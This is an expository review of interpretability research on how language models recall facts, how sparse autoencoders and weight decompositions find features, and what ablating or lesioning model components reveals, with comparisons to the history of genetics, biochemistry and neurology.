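To study enrichment, Geva and colleagues converted the model's vector at the end of the subject's name into a ranking of words and examined the top 50. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share fell by about 88 per cent when they switched off the early feed-forward blocks, but by less than 30 per cent when they switched off attention. The conversion from vector to words is approximate, especially in early layers.

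For the third step, extraction, Geva and colleagues checked whether the word most favoured by an attention layer's output was the model's final answer. It was, in at least one layer, for 68.2 per cent of the sentences. The attribute had ranked about 1,000th on average in the enriched subject, so attention did more than copy the subject's top word. Extraction also depended on enrichment. When they gave the attention layers an early version of the subject, the share of sentences with an extraction fell by up to half.

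Unlike Meng and colleagues, Geva and colleagues found that attention may also store facts. In about 30 per cent of extractions in GPT-2 XL, the weights of some attention head already linked the subject to the attribute. These links were spread over 150 heads, some of which held hundreds. The three steps are a complex localization, but one of the subtasks, storing the facts, seems to be shared by MLP layers and attention heads.

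### Contributions that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that part of factual recall doesn't work as a chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. They studied a small handwritten set of facts, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, and split the final score of each possible answer into the contributions of single heads and feed-forward blocks. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads take information from the subject and favour words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others take information from the relation and favour countries in general, such as "Italy" and "Spain". Mixed heads do both, and the feed-forward blocks at the last word also favour countries.

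The right answer wins because it is on both lists. Here is an example with invented scores and only three possible answers:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain | Probability of "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 | 47 per cent |
| From the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 47 per cent |
| Both added | 4 | 2 | 2 | 79 per cent |

A model turns scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. An answer that scores two points higher than another is therefore about seven times as probable.

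This explains some behaviour that a strict sequence would not. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still favours "basketball". In Geva and colleagues' account, the relation selects the right attribute, so heads should not favour "basketball" here. Both findings can hold if some heads select by relation and others don't. The types of head are partly a matter of convention, however. Chughtai and colleagues called a head a subject head if the subject's words contributed over ten times as much through it as the relation's words, a relation head in the reverse case, and a mixed head otherwise.

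Later researchers found similar additive effects in larger tasks. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) concerns facts that change, such as who held an office in a given year. In four models, the year affects the answer both through the subject and directly at the last word. Both routes operate in most sentences, and their contributions add up.

### How far the steps carry over to other models

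Later tests have supported the order of the steps. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) describes tests in four model designs, using facts and simpler tasks such as forming plurals. At the last word, the relation began to control the output in the middle layers, while the subject began to do so only in late layers.

Enrichment looks less like a single step than it did in 2023. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports a search for the smallest set of layers that the subject must pass through before the model can recall a given attribute. The set often contains only a few layers, with gaps between them, and every layer in it is necessary. "Enrichment" may therefore name several operations, just as "zymase" named several enzymes.

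The components most important for recall also vary. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) attributes recall mainly to early feed-forward blocks in GPT-type models, but more to attention in the Qwen family. Park and Jo also traced a Qwen model and found feed-forward blocks most important, with attention second, so the difference between model families may depend on the method. In the diffusion models they studied, the main site was again the early-to-middle feed-forward blocks at the end of the subject's name, though the effect was weaker and more spread out.

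The same site may contain something different in a diffusion model. A left-to-right model processes "Beats Music" without access to the words after it, so it can't adjust the enriched subject to the question, whereas a diffusion model can. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the first attention layer merges the wording of the relation into the subject. This layer kept 84 per cent of its usual effect when the subject's words could draw only on the relation.

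### Comparison with yeast

The enriched subject representation is the best candidate for an intermediate, like the hexose diphosphate in yeast. One set of parts makes it and another uses it. Causal tracing also resembles the experiments in which Srb and Horowitz fed ornithine to moulds that couldn't make it. In both cases the researcher damages an early step, supplies what it should have produced, and checks whether the later steps can complete the process.

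When a poison blocks one step of fermentation in yeast extract, the compound before that step accumulates. Blocking attention from extracting an attribute causes no such buildup, because attention copies from the enriched subject without using it up. Researchers don't need the buildup, because they can read the activations of every layer directly. The enriched subject is hard to interpret because it mixes many attributes. Like Harden and Young's coferment, the term names whatever is found at one stage, which may be several things with different roles.

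Researchers also have no counterpart to the conservation of atoms, which let chemists reject a proposed reaction if the atoms on its two sides didn't match. In a transformer, the contributions to the score of "Italy" add up almost exactly, so researchers can work out how much each head contributed, but they can't use the sum to tell which steps are possible. The heads also contribute in parallel, unlike the enzymes in a pathway. Yeast can't complete the pathway without one of its enzymes, but a model that loses its relation heads may still answer correctly if the subject heads raise the right word's score enough.

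None of these studies reports anything like the ATP cycle, in which later reactions restore what earlier ones need. Such a cycle can't occur within one pass through a transformer, because each layer runs once and sends its output only to later layers. It can arise only across passes, when the model takes in words it has already produced.

Park and Jo found an effect of this kind in LLaDA. They edited facts whose new answers were several word fragments long. In cases where the model predicted every fragment correctly with all the blanks empty, it got at least one fragment wrong 33 to 53 per cent of the time after they filled in another correctly. Editing success fell from 92 per cent for answers of one fragment to 27 per cent for answers of four. When Park and Jo prepared the edits with partly filled answers as well as empty ones, the rate for four fragments rose to 73 per cent. The effect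 of the edited layers therefore depends on what the model has already written, but nothing in this loop is used up and restored as ATP is.

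## Neurons, learned features and mistaken lists of functions in networks

Researchers tracing factual recall mostly assumed that the right parts to study were the ones engineers had built, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and that the right functions to look for were ones with familiar names, such as storing a fact. Either assumption can be wrong. Punnett divided plants into unit-characters, which turned out not to be the units of heredity, and Gall looked for the organs of faculties that may not exist. More careful work with the same parts or the same list of functions would not have corrected either mistake.

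### Labelling single neurons

The neuron is the smallest part that engineers build into a network. In 2017 David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues published Network Dissection, a method for labelling neurons in networks that recognize images. They collected images in which people had marked the pixels that belong to a lamp, a tree, a striped texture and many other concepts. For each neuron, they found the pixels where it responded most strongly and compared them with the pixels of each concept, across all the images:

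overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) compared the image regions that strongly activated each neuron with the regions labelled with each concept. It called a neuron a detector for the concept with the greatest overlap, provided this was above 4 per cent. Replacing the neurons with random mixtures of neurons produced far fewer detectors, so neurons in these networks are not arbitrary divisions, as cubes cut from a cell would be.

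A neuron that meets a threshold of 4 per cent may still respond to many other things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that many neurons and attention heads are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In this they resemble pleiotropic genes. A neuron's effect also often depends on other neurons, as a gene's effect depends on other genes in epistasis.

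### How a sparse autoencoder works

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more properties than it has neurons. Each property is a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons. A list of 768 numbers allows only 768 directions exactly at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly so. These interfere with each other only a little when few properties are present at once.

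If the hypothesis is right, researchers should look for directions instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that they train to find them:

1. They run a language model on a large amount of text and store its activations at one layer. In GPT-2 small, this gives a list *x* of 768 numbers for each word.
2. An encoder converts *x* into a much longer list *f*, of perhaps 49,152 numbers, most of them zero. Each position in this list is a latent.
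3. A decoder has one direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds up the results to produce *x̂*, a reconstruction of *x*.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this quantity small:

|*x* − *x̂*|<sup>2</sup> + λ(*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> + …)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes active latents, so that only a few are active on each word. The researcher chooses the number of latents and λ, which sets the balance between the two terms. She then reads the passages on which a latent is most active and labels it.

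### Splitting and absorption

A larger autoencoder often has several latents where a smaller one has one. For example, a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. This is called feature splitting, and it can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for words that begin with a capital L and another for words that begin with a small l, and pointed out that whether one latent or two is more useful may depend on the purpose.

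They also found a more serious fault in an autoencoder for the model Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a probe could read its first letter from the activations. A second latent, active only on forms of the word "short", supplied the information. Its direction contained a small component of "starts with S". Ablating this latent had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but almost none after Chanin and colleagues removed that component.

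They call this feature absorption, and the penalty on active latents explains it. Suppose that "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" are two directions, *s* and *t*, each of length 1 and at right angles, and that the activations for "short" are *s* + *t*. If each direction has its own latent, both latents have the value 1 and the penalty is 2λ. If the second latent points halfway between *s* and *t*, it can produce *s* + *t* by itself with a value of √2, and the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the one with the lower penalty.

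Absorption should therefore occur whenever one property always comes with another. Chanin and colleagues tested this with four invented features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language model autoencoders they examined.

This explanation passes the test for progress rather than rescue because it predicts where else latents will have gaps. Relabelling the first latent "starts with S, except *short*" would be a rescue, because the new label would fit the known exception without predicting any others.

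### Missing and composite features

Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be divided further).

Researchers tested whether smaller autoencoders were complete by adding latents from larger ones. If an added latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller autoencoder was missing something. In GPT-2 small, 657 of the latents in a 1,536-latent autoencoder, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a 768-latent autoencoder. The smaller autoencoder made noticeably larger errors on text where these latents were active.

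To test whether latents can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It described each direction as a combination of about four simpler ones. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The simpler directions accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions, so the breakdown is incomplete.

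The penalty on active latents can explain composite features too. An autoencoder can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. If it instead has nine latents, one for each combination, only one is active. "Blue square" then looks like a basic unit, although the network may handle colour and shape separately. Small autoencoders miss features and large ones combine them, so Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They studied only two models and did not include the largest autoencoders.

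### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual quality measures distinguish true features from false ones. They first made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Autoencoders of four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The recovered directions were mostly the most common ones.

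Korznikov and colleagues then compared autoencoders for real language models with versions in which they had fixed or restricted some of the weights at random values:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well people or programs can describe the latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a given concept with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one property of the output without others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

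A good score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. The trained latents may still be meaningful, because the partly random versions could also learn a good deal. In one of them, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point.

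Researchers still use these methods and related ones. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a study of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku that used transcoders, which are trained to reproduce what a layer computes instead of its activations. The model read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and was asked to suggest another symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, a sign of the pregnancy complication preeclampsia. When the study's researchers suppressed the features they had found for preeclampsia, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, a sign of a rival diagnosis.

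Moving from neurons to features was progress here, because the features predicted how a specific change inside the model would alter its answer. But a feature can make correct predictions of this kind without being canonical. A researcher who finds no feature for a property also can't conclude that the network doesn't represent that property, because the autoencoder may have missed it.

### Decomposing the weights

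Autoencoders describe a network's activations, but the weights do the computing. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided the weights instead, in a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They wrote each table of weights, *W*, as a sum of simple pieces:

*W* ≈ *u*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + *u*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

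Each piece responds to one direction, *v*, in its input and adds another direction, *u*, to its output. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces must also leave the output nearly unchanged. An earlier version of the method tested random combinations, whereas this one searches for the combination that changes the output most.

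This last condition should discourage splitting. If two pieces perform the same operation, one supposedly for capital L and the other for small l, the second should be unneeded when the input has a capital L. But if a researcher leaves it in, it still acts on the input and changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting than with transcoders. They also found that the pieces of an attention layer usually span several heads, so at least in this model the heads are not the working parts.

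Their method makes a riskier prediction than an autoencoder does, because a single harmful combination of removals would count against it, so it is progress by the same test. But these are the developers' own results on one small model. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out that such decompositions aren't unique, since one table of weights can be the sum of many different sets of pieces. They narrow the choice by tying each piece to the activation features it reads or writes, and they apply this to Qwen-3-8B, a much larger model. But if those features are partly arbitrary, the pieces tied to them will be too.

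### Black and white, or mine and yours

A researcher can also choose the wrong list of properties. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, giving it only lists of moves and not the rules or a picture of the board. They used probes to test whether its activations contained the colour of the disc on each square. A linear probe, which can only multiply activations by fixed numbers and add them up, did poorly, but a more complicated probe did well. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not linearly.

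Neel Nanda and colleagues later changed the labels. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the player about to move. A linear probe could now read the board very accurately. The two descriptions are related as follows:

| | Disc belongs to the player about to move | Disc belongs to the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Black to move** | black | white |
| **White to move** | white | black |

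Let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let *b* be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *m* and *b* are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe for colour computes *pm* + *qb* + *r* and should give a positive score for black and a negative one for white. The scores for the two black cases add up to 2*r*, and so do the scores for the two white cases. This would require 2*r* to be both positive and negative, so no choice of *p*, *q* and *r* works.

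Tracking "mine" and "yours" also suits the network's task, because the rules are the same for both players and the network can use one procedure for every turn. Li and colleagues made a smaller mistake than Gall, since they were right that the network tracks the board but wrong about the categories it uses. The new description let Nanda and colleagues change a disc from "yours" to "mine" by simple addition to the activations, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

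### Knowledge or patterns of wording

Researchers who looked for knowledge neurons assumed that a neuron's function could be to store a fact. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested grammar with the method that had identified these neurons. In the model BERT, it picked out one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Suppressing them shifted the probabilities of singular and plural words. By the same standard used to say that the method locates facts, it also locates the rule that "those" goes with "horses", which few people would call a fact about the world.

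Niu and colleagues also tested whether edits change a model's knowledge. If they do, a model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada", and a model taught what a dentist does about a toothache should give the same answer about tooth pain. The editing methods did badly on both tests. Niu and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks hold "token expression patterns", regularities in how words follow one another, rather than knowledge.

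The conclusion goes further than the evidence. The failed edits show that the methods change less than a whole fact, but the model might store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately. A person can also know something in one direction and be slow to recall it in the other. Whether storing a fact this way counts as knowledge depends partly on how "knowledge" is defined.

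The critical half of the proposal does well on the test for progress and rescue, because it led Niu and colleagues to try the method on grammar and to check synonyms. The new label does less well, because almost anything a neuron does in a language model could count as a pattern of wording. The label therefore predicts little until someone specifies which patterns a given neuron holds. The label "semantic memory" has the same weakness.

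### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did specify the patterns. They asked whether language models calculate with a general procedure or remember the answers. Using activation patching on four models, they first found the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that matter for problems such as "226 − 68 =". When they replaced the activations of everything else with averages, the remaining circuit kept 96 per cent of the model's performance. In the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, they narrowed the feed-forward blocks down to about 200 neurons per layer in the upper half of the model, roughly 1.5 per cent of each layer's neurons.

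They then plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers. One neuron was active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Several such neurons can together solve a problem that none could solve alone. Suppose one group of neurons raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, a second raises those of answers ending in 8, and a third raises those of answers from 140 to 165. Only 158 fits all three patterns, so it gets the highest total score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, and could assign 91 per cent of the most important neurons to some heuristic. That figure depends on a lenient rule, which counted a neuron if about 60 per cent of the problems that activated it most fitted the pattern.

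The heuristics describe the function better than "addition", which had been the obvious name, because they predict which problems the network should do worse on if someone removes a particular group of neurons.

The new list may need revising too. According to Queloz and Beckmann, Feucht and colleagues found in 2026 that Llama-3.1-8B does many kinds of addition with the same 28 neurons in one layer. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The neurons represent a number by its position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 4, 9, 14 and 19 share a position on the circle of 5 but have different positions on the circle of 20.

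A neuron that seems to follow the rule "the answer ends in 8" could be one reading from the circle of 10, and so part of a general procedure, but someone who examined it alone would call it a heuristic. Queloz and Beckmann warn against inferring from one crude component that the whole computation is crude. Both accounts may be partly right, because the two studies used different versions of Llama, and Nikankin and colleagues also covered subtraction, multiplication and division.

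### One correct decomposition, or several

Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim of decomposition as carving a network "at its joints", which suggests there is one correct way to do it. Bushnaq and colleagues say that pieces of the weights that meet all their conditions would be strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms. They add in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy examples. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

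Genetics supports the search less than it may seem to. Geneticists did find a better unit after abandoning unit-characters, but Morgan's group kept the genes and changed their account of what genes do, whereas interpretability researchers who abandoned neurons also had to find new parts. Genes also had independent support. Anyone who repeated Sturtevant's crosses would get roughly the same map, and chemists could later examine the same genes by entirely different methods. The latents of an autoencoder vary with its size, penalty, training text and even the random numbers it starts from. Until researchers find the same features by different methods, the case that features are the units a system uses is weaker than the case for genes.

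Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network must have one correct decomposition. Biologists describe a nerve cell's firing as a single activity when they study a brain circuit, and as the opening and closing of channels when they study the cell, and neither level is more real than the other. On this view, which Williams and colleagues call explanatory pluralism, feature splitting is a problem only for those who assume there is one true list of features, and researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and change what a network does.

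Chen and colleagues found some support for this in a 2026 study that Queloz and Beckmann also report. They searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that can perform a given task, making each search less likely to reuse connections from earlier ones, and found several circuits with little overlap.

Pluralism deals well with splitting, because one latent for L and a pair for capital and small l can both be accurate. It doesn't justify absorption, because the label "starts with S" is a false prediction for a latent that is inactive on "short", whatever the researcher's purpose. Pluralists also have to say what to do when someone needs a complete list. An engineer needs only one working feature to change how a model writes about bridges, but to show that the model has no hidden mechanism for deceiving its users, she has to know that her decomposition leaves nothing out.

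## What removing parts of a network shows

Flourens and Lashley thought that for complex functions, the amount of brain tissue lost matters but its location doesn't, while Ferrier's experiments on monkeys suggested that location matters. Researchers who work on language models can test this more thoroughly, because they can damage each layer in turn, starting from an undamaged copy every time. They have found that location matters, but that some networks can lose almost any single part with little visible effect.

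### Compensation without learning

Some of Flourens's animals recovered after losing a small part of the hemispheres, and something that looks similar happens in neural networks. When researchers ablate an important attention head, heads in later layers often increase their contributions and partly compensate. Thomas McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023, and Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied it further in 2024 as "self-repair". In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues regard it as a sign of built-in redundancy.

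The network learns nothing when this happens, because its weights stay the same. If a head's output is missing from the running lists of numbers, later layers receive different inputs and so produce different outputs. Here is an invented example in which the right next word is "Mary". Head A raises the score of "Mary". Head B, in a later layer, does so only if the list doesn't already favour that name:

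| | A adds | B adds | Score of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A removed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B removed | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A lowers the score by only 1, although A was contributing all 4 points, because B then makes up the other 3. Removing B while A is intact changes nothing, so B looks irrelevant. In the house with two ways of heating water, B would be an electric element that switches on only when the boiler fails.

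Compensation can also happen without a backup head. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it rescales the running list to a standard size. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the list, so the rescaling magnifies what the other components added.

All this happens while the network computes its first word after the damage, and it doesn't improve with time. A stroke patient recovers over weeks or months, as the brain itself changes. A network can recover in this slower way only if someone retrains it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, tried this with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. They overwrote some experts with random weights, froze them, and retrained the others on everyday conversations. They report that the model regained part of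 its lost language ability.

### Damage in five small models

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) tested whether different kinds of damage cause different symptoms. They used five models of about a billion weights each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, and damaged one table of weights in one layer at a time. Each layer has seven kinds of table. In attention, the query and key tables determine which earlier words a head draws on, while the value and output tables determine what it carries over from them. The other three, called up, gate and down, belong to the feed-forward block. Each lesion set either all of a table's weights to zero or a random quarter, half or three-quarters of them.

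The damaged models then answered 20 prompts from a text version of a clinical aphasia test, with tasks such as describing a scene or repeating something. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked which of 21 symptoms each answer showed. Roll and colleagues made 2,528 lesions and scored 112,426 outputs.

Attention and feed-forward damage caused about the same amount of trouble. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8 per cent of answers after attention damage and 59.4 per cent after feed-forward damage. Someone who only counted errors, as Lashley did with his rats, might have concluded that it hardly matters which kind of component is missing. To compare the symptoms themselves, Roll and colleagues matched lesions in the same model and layer with the same severity, and calculated

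distance = √(*d*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *d*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + *d*<sub>21</sub><sup>2</sup>)

where each *d* is the difference in how often one symptom occurred. The distance was 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 when they set the whole table to zero. Distances this large rarely arose when they shuffled the names of the components.

The difference is therefore real but small. About half of the squared distance comes from one symptom, unclear meaning, which was 2.7 points more common after feed-forward damage. Of the eight symptoms that differed most, only unclear meaning and false starts differed by clearly more than chance. False starts were also more common after feed-forward damage, which fits poorly with Roll and colleagues' summary that attention damage impairs fluency more. The overall difference remained when they compared lesions that caused equally many symptoms, so larger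 feed-forward lesions are unlikely to explain it.

Missing grammatical words and very short sentences were most common after lesions in the first layers, while malformed words and false starts were most common after lesions about 60 per cent of the way through the network. Roll and colleagues suggest that early layers work out meaning and grammar and that later ones put them into words. But they scaled each symptom separately to find its peak, and symptoms involving malformed sounds appeared in only about 0.2 per cent of outputs, so the location of those peaks depends on few cases.

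Lesions in the last 30 per cent of the layers had almost no effect. Compensation by later layers can't easily explain this, because few layers come after the lesioned ones.

### How the symptoms differ from patients'

Roll and colleagues also scored 6,000 samples of human speech, of which 5,000 came from people with five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without it. Some of the rates, in per cent, were very different:

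| Symptom | Human speech | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2 | 14.4 |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Empty speech | 14.1 | 0.2 |
| Drifting off topic | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Repeating in a loop | 10.9 | 43.4 |

Trouble finding words is the hallmark of aphasia, but the models almost never had it. This may be partly because a language model always has a most probable next word to produce. The many loops depend partly on how Roll and colleagues generated the text. They always took the most probable word, which encourages repetition. When they instead chose words partly at random and penalized repetition, the loops that followed damage to the gate table disappeared in one of the models.

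The combinations of symptoms also differed. In a smaller set of texts that speech specialists had scored, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classic type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model samples did. Roll and colleagues conclude that the syndromes come from the organization of the human brain, which includes the layout of its arteries, and not from the structure of language.

### A model that needed more damage

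Roll and colleagues also ran the experiment on a model with 7 billion weights. Removing a component from one layer caused no symptoms their test could detect, and removing components in pairs caused very few. The difference between components reappeared when they damaged several layers at once. Setting a quarter of the weights in the gate tables to zero made the model repeat itself in a loop in 41 per cent of its answers, while doing the same to the key tables did so in 2 per cent.

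If only single layers had been removed, the 7-billion-parameter model would have looked as undivided as the cerebral hemispheres looked to Flourens. The larger lesions suggest that its layers can substitute for each other but its different kinds of component can't. However, this was a brief check on one model, and the test may have missed mild impairments.

### Imitating Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia

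Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, published in January, claim that selective damage can reproduce particular types of aphasia. They used an ordinary model, OLMo, and its mixture-of-experts relative, OLMoE, and worked as follows:

1. They trained one copy of each model on transcripts of patients with Broca's aphasia and another on transcripts of patients with Wernicke's.
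2. They ranked the experts in OLMoE, and the neurons in OLMo, by how much they contributed while each copy learned to talk like the patients.
3. They returned to the original models and damaged the highest-ranked 0.5 to 2 per cent.
4. They tested the damaged models with a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, which clinicians use to score patients from 0 to 100.

Damage to the selected parts lowered the score more than the same amount of random damage. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions led to similar final scores, but in OLMoE the Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster. When asked how they were today, OLMoE with a Broca lesion answered only "Yes", and OLMo with a Wernicke lesion replied that the questioner was not an AI model.

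A total score measures the severity of an impairment but not its type. To show that they had produced two types, Wang and colleagues would need a double dissociation between comprehension and fluency. They trained a separate program to distinguish the two types from text, and it recognized the intended type in 80 to 95 per cent of cases, but they applied it to the copies trained on patients' speech, not to the damaged models. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, just above the clinical threshold of 93.8, so even a slight loss would count as aphasia.

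Another weakness of Part 2 of their procedure is that the components that change most when a model learns to imitate a patient aren't necessarily the ones whose removal would produce the patient's symptoms. Roll and colleagues accept that some lesions resemble one group of patients more than another, but only when researchers look for the resemblance and set aside the much larger differences. The January study is better evidence that a mixture-of-experts model is easier to divide into parts than an ordinary one.

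### Capabilities that depend on a few heads

The best evidence for localization comes from narrower abilities. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found that setting the output of five attention heads to zero can greatly reduce a model's ability to solve mathematical word problems or write programs. It hardly affected four general tests of reading, reasoning and knowledge:

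| Model | Loss on maths problems | Loss on programming | Loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 22.8 | 6.9 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 40.8 | 10.4 | 1.0–1.3 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 40.6 | 11.7 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 31.7 | 49.0 | 0.7–1.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 60.5 | 34.9 | 1.0–3.7 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 23.3 | 36.0 | 0.2–2.2 |

The losses are in percentage points. The researchers chose a separate set of five heads for each model and ability. They say larger models localize abilities more strongly, but the table only partly supports this, since the largest Qwen model lost the least on maths.

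To find the heads in the 8-billion Llama model by removing them one at a time, a researcher would have to test 1,024 heads in each of five rounds. Bair and colleagues instead removed random groups of heads, measured the model's accuracy each time, and looked for the numbers that best fit

accuracy ≈ baseline + *x*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *x*<sub>1024</sub>*r*<sub>1024</sub>

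where *r* is 1 if a head is missing and 0 if it isn't, and *x* is the effect of losing it. The fit favours solutions in which most *x* are zero, so one or two hundred measurements are often enough. The equation assumes that the effects of losing different heads add up, which is false for a head and its backup. But random groups sometimes include both, so this method can find backups that single removals would miss.

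Two of the five heads in this model account for most of the loss on maths problems. Nikankin and colleagues had already found both by activation patching, and reported that one attends mainly to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. Heads that Bair and colleagues chose using word problems also mattered for plain arithmetic, and heads chosen using plain arithmetic also mattered for word problems. The two methods and the two tests gave consistent results, and the heads have narrow functions, as in the localizations that survived in biology.

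The evidence for the other heads is weaker. With 100 measurements, the method found on average only a third of the top five heads identified by removing heads one at a time. It also sometimes returned heads in the first two layers that matter for many tasks. Removing one of these lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 81 points on maths and 38 on the general tests. Bair and colleagues excluded such heads from the lists, which partly explains the selectivity in the table. When they kept the selected heads and removed most of the others, the model performed badly, so the selected heads, though necessary for the task, are not sufficient.

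A head can also be necessary for a different reason than its label suggests. In the two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced the score on a test of hazardous knowledge to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The same removal hurt performance just as much on a test of general knowledge with a very similar format, and Bair and colleagues suspect that the head deals with the format of the questions rather than storing hazardous knowledge.

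### Parts shared by two social abilities

A lesion that impairs two abilities may show that they share a part, just as coloured flowers and hairy leaves depended on the same factors in Saunders's stocks. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for parts shared by theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe or want, and pragmatic language, which includes understanding irony and hints. Across 48 models, those that did well on one usually did well on the other (correlation 0.68).

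They then borrowed a method from brain scanning. They gave 20 models stories that require reasoning about beliefs, along with similar stories that don't, such as one about an outdated bus timetable. They selected the positions in the running lists whose values differed most between the two kinds of story, at most 1 per cent of all positions, and set them to zero. This lowered performance on both abilities but did not clearly lower scores on the two general language tests.

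If the selected positions serve social reasoning in particular, removing them should harm pragmatic language more than language in general. This prediction was not confirmed either, because the difference was too uncertain. Tsvilodub and colleagues estimate that removing a control group of the least selective positions had about three-quarters as much effect on both abilities as removing the selected ones, so only the remaining quarter is evidence that the selected positions have a specialized role.

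The removal also impaired entity tracking, the ability to follow where things are as a text describes changes, by a similar amount. Understanding a story about a false belief often requires remembering, for example, that someone moved the keys from a bowl to a drawer, so the shared parts may track objects rather than minds. Tsvilodub and colleagues were also puzzled that removing the parts they found with stories about speakers' intentions, which should matter most for pragmatic language, did not have the predicted effect.

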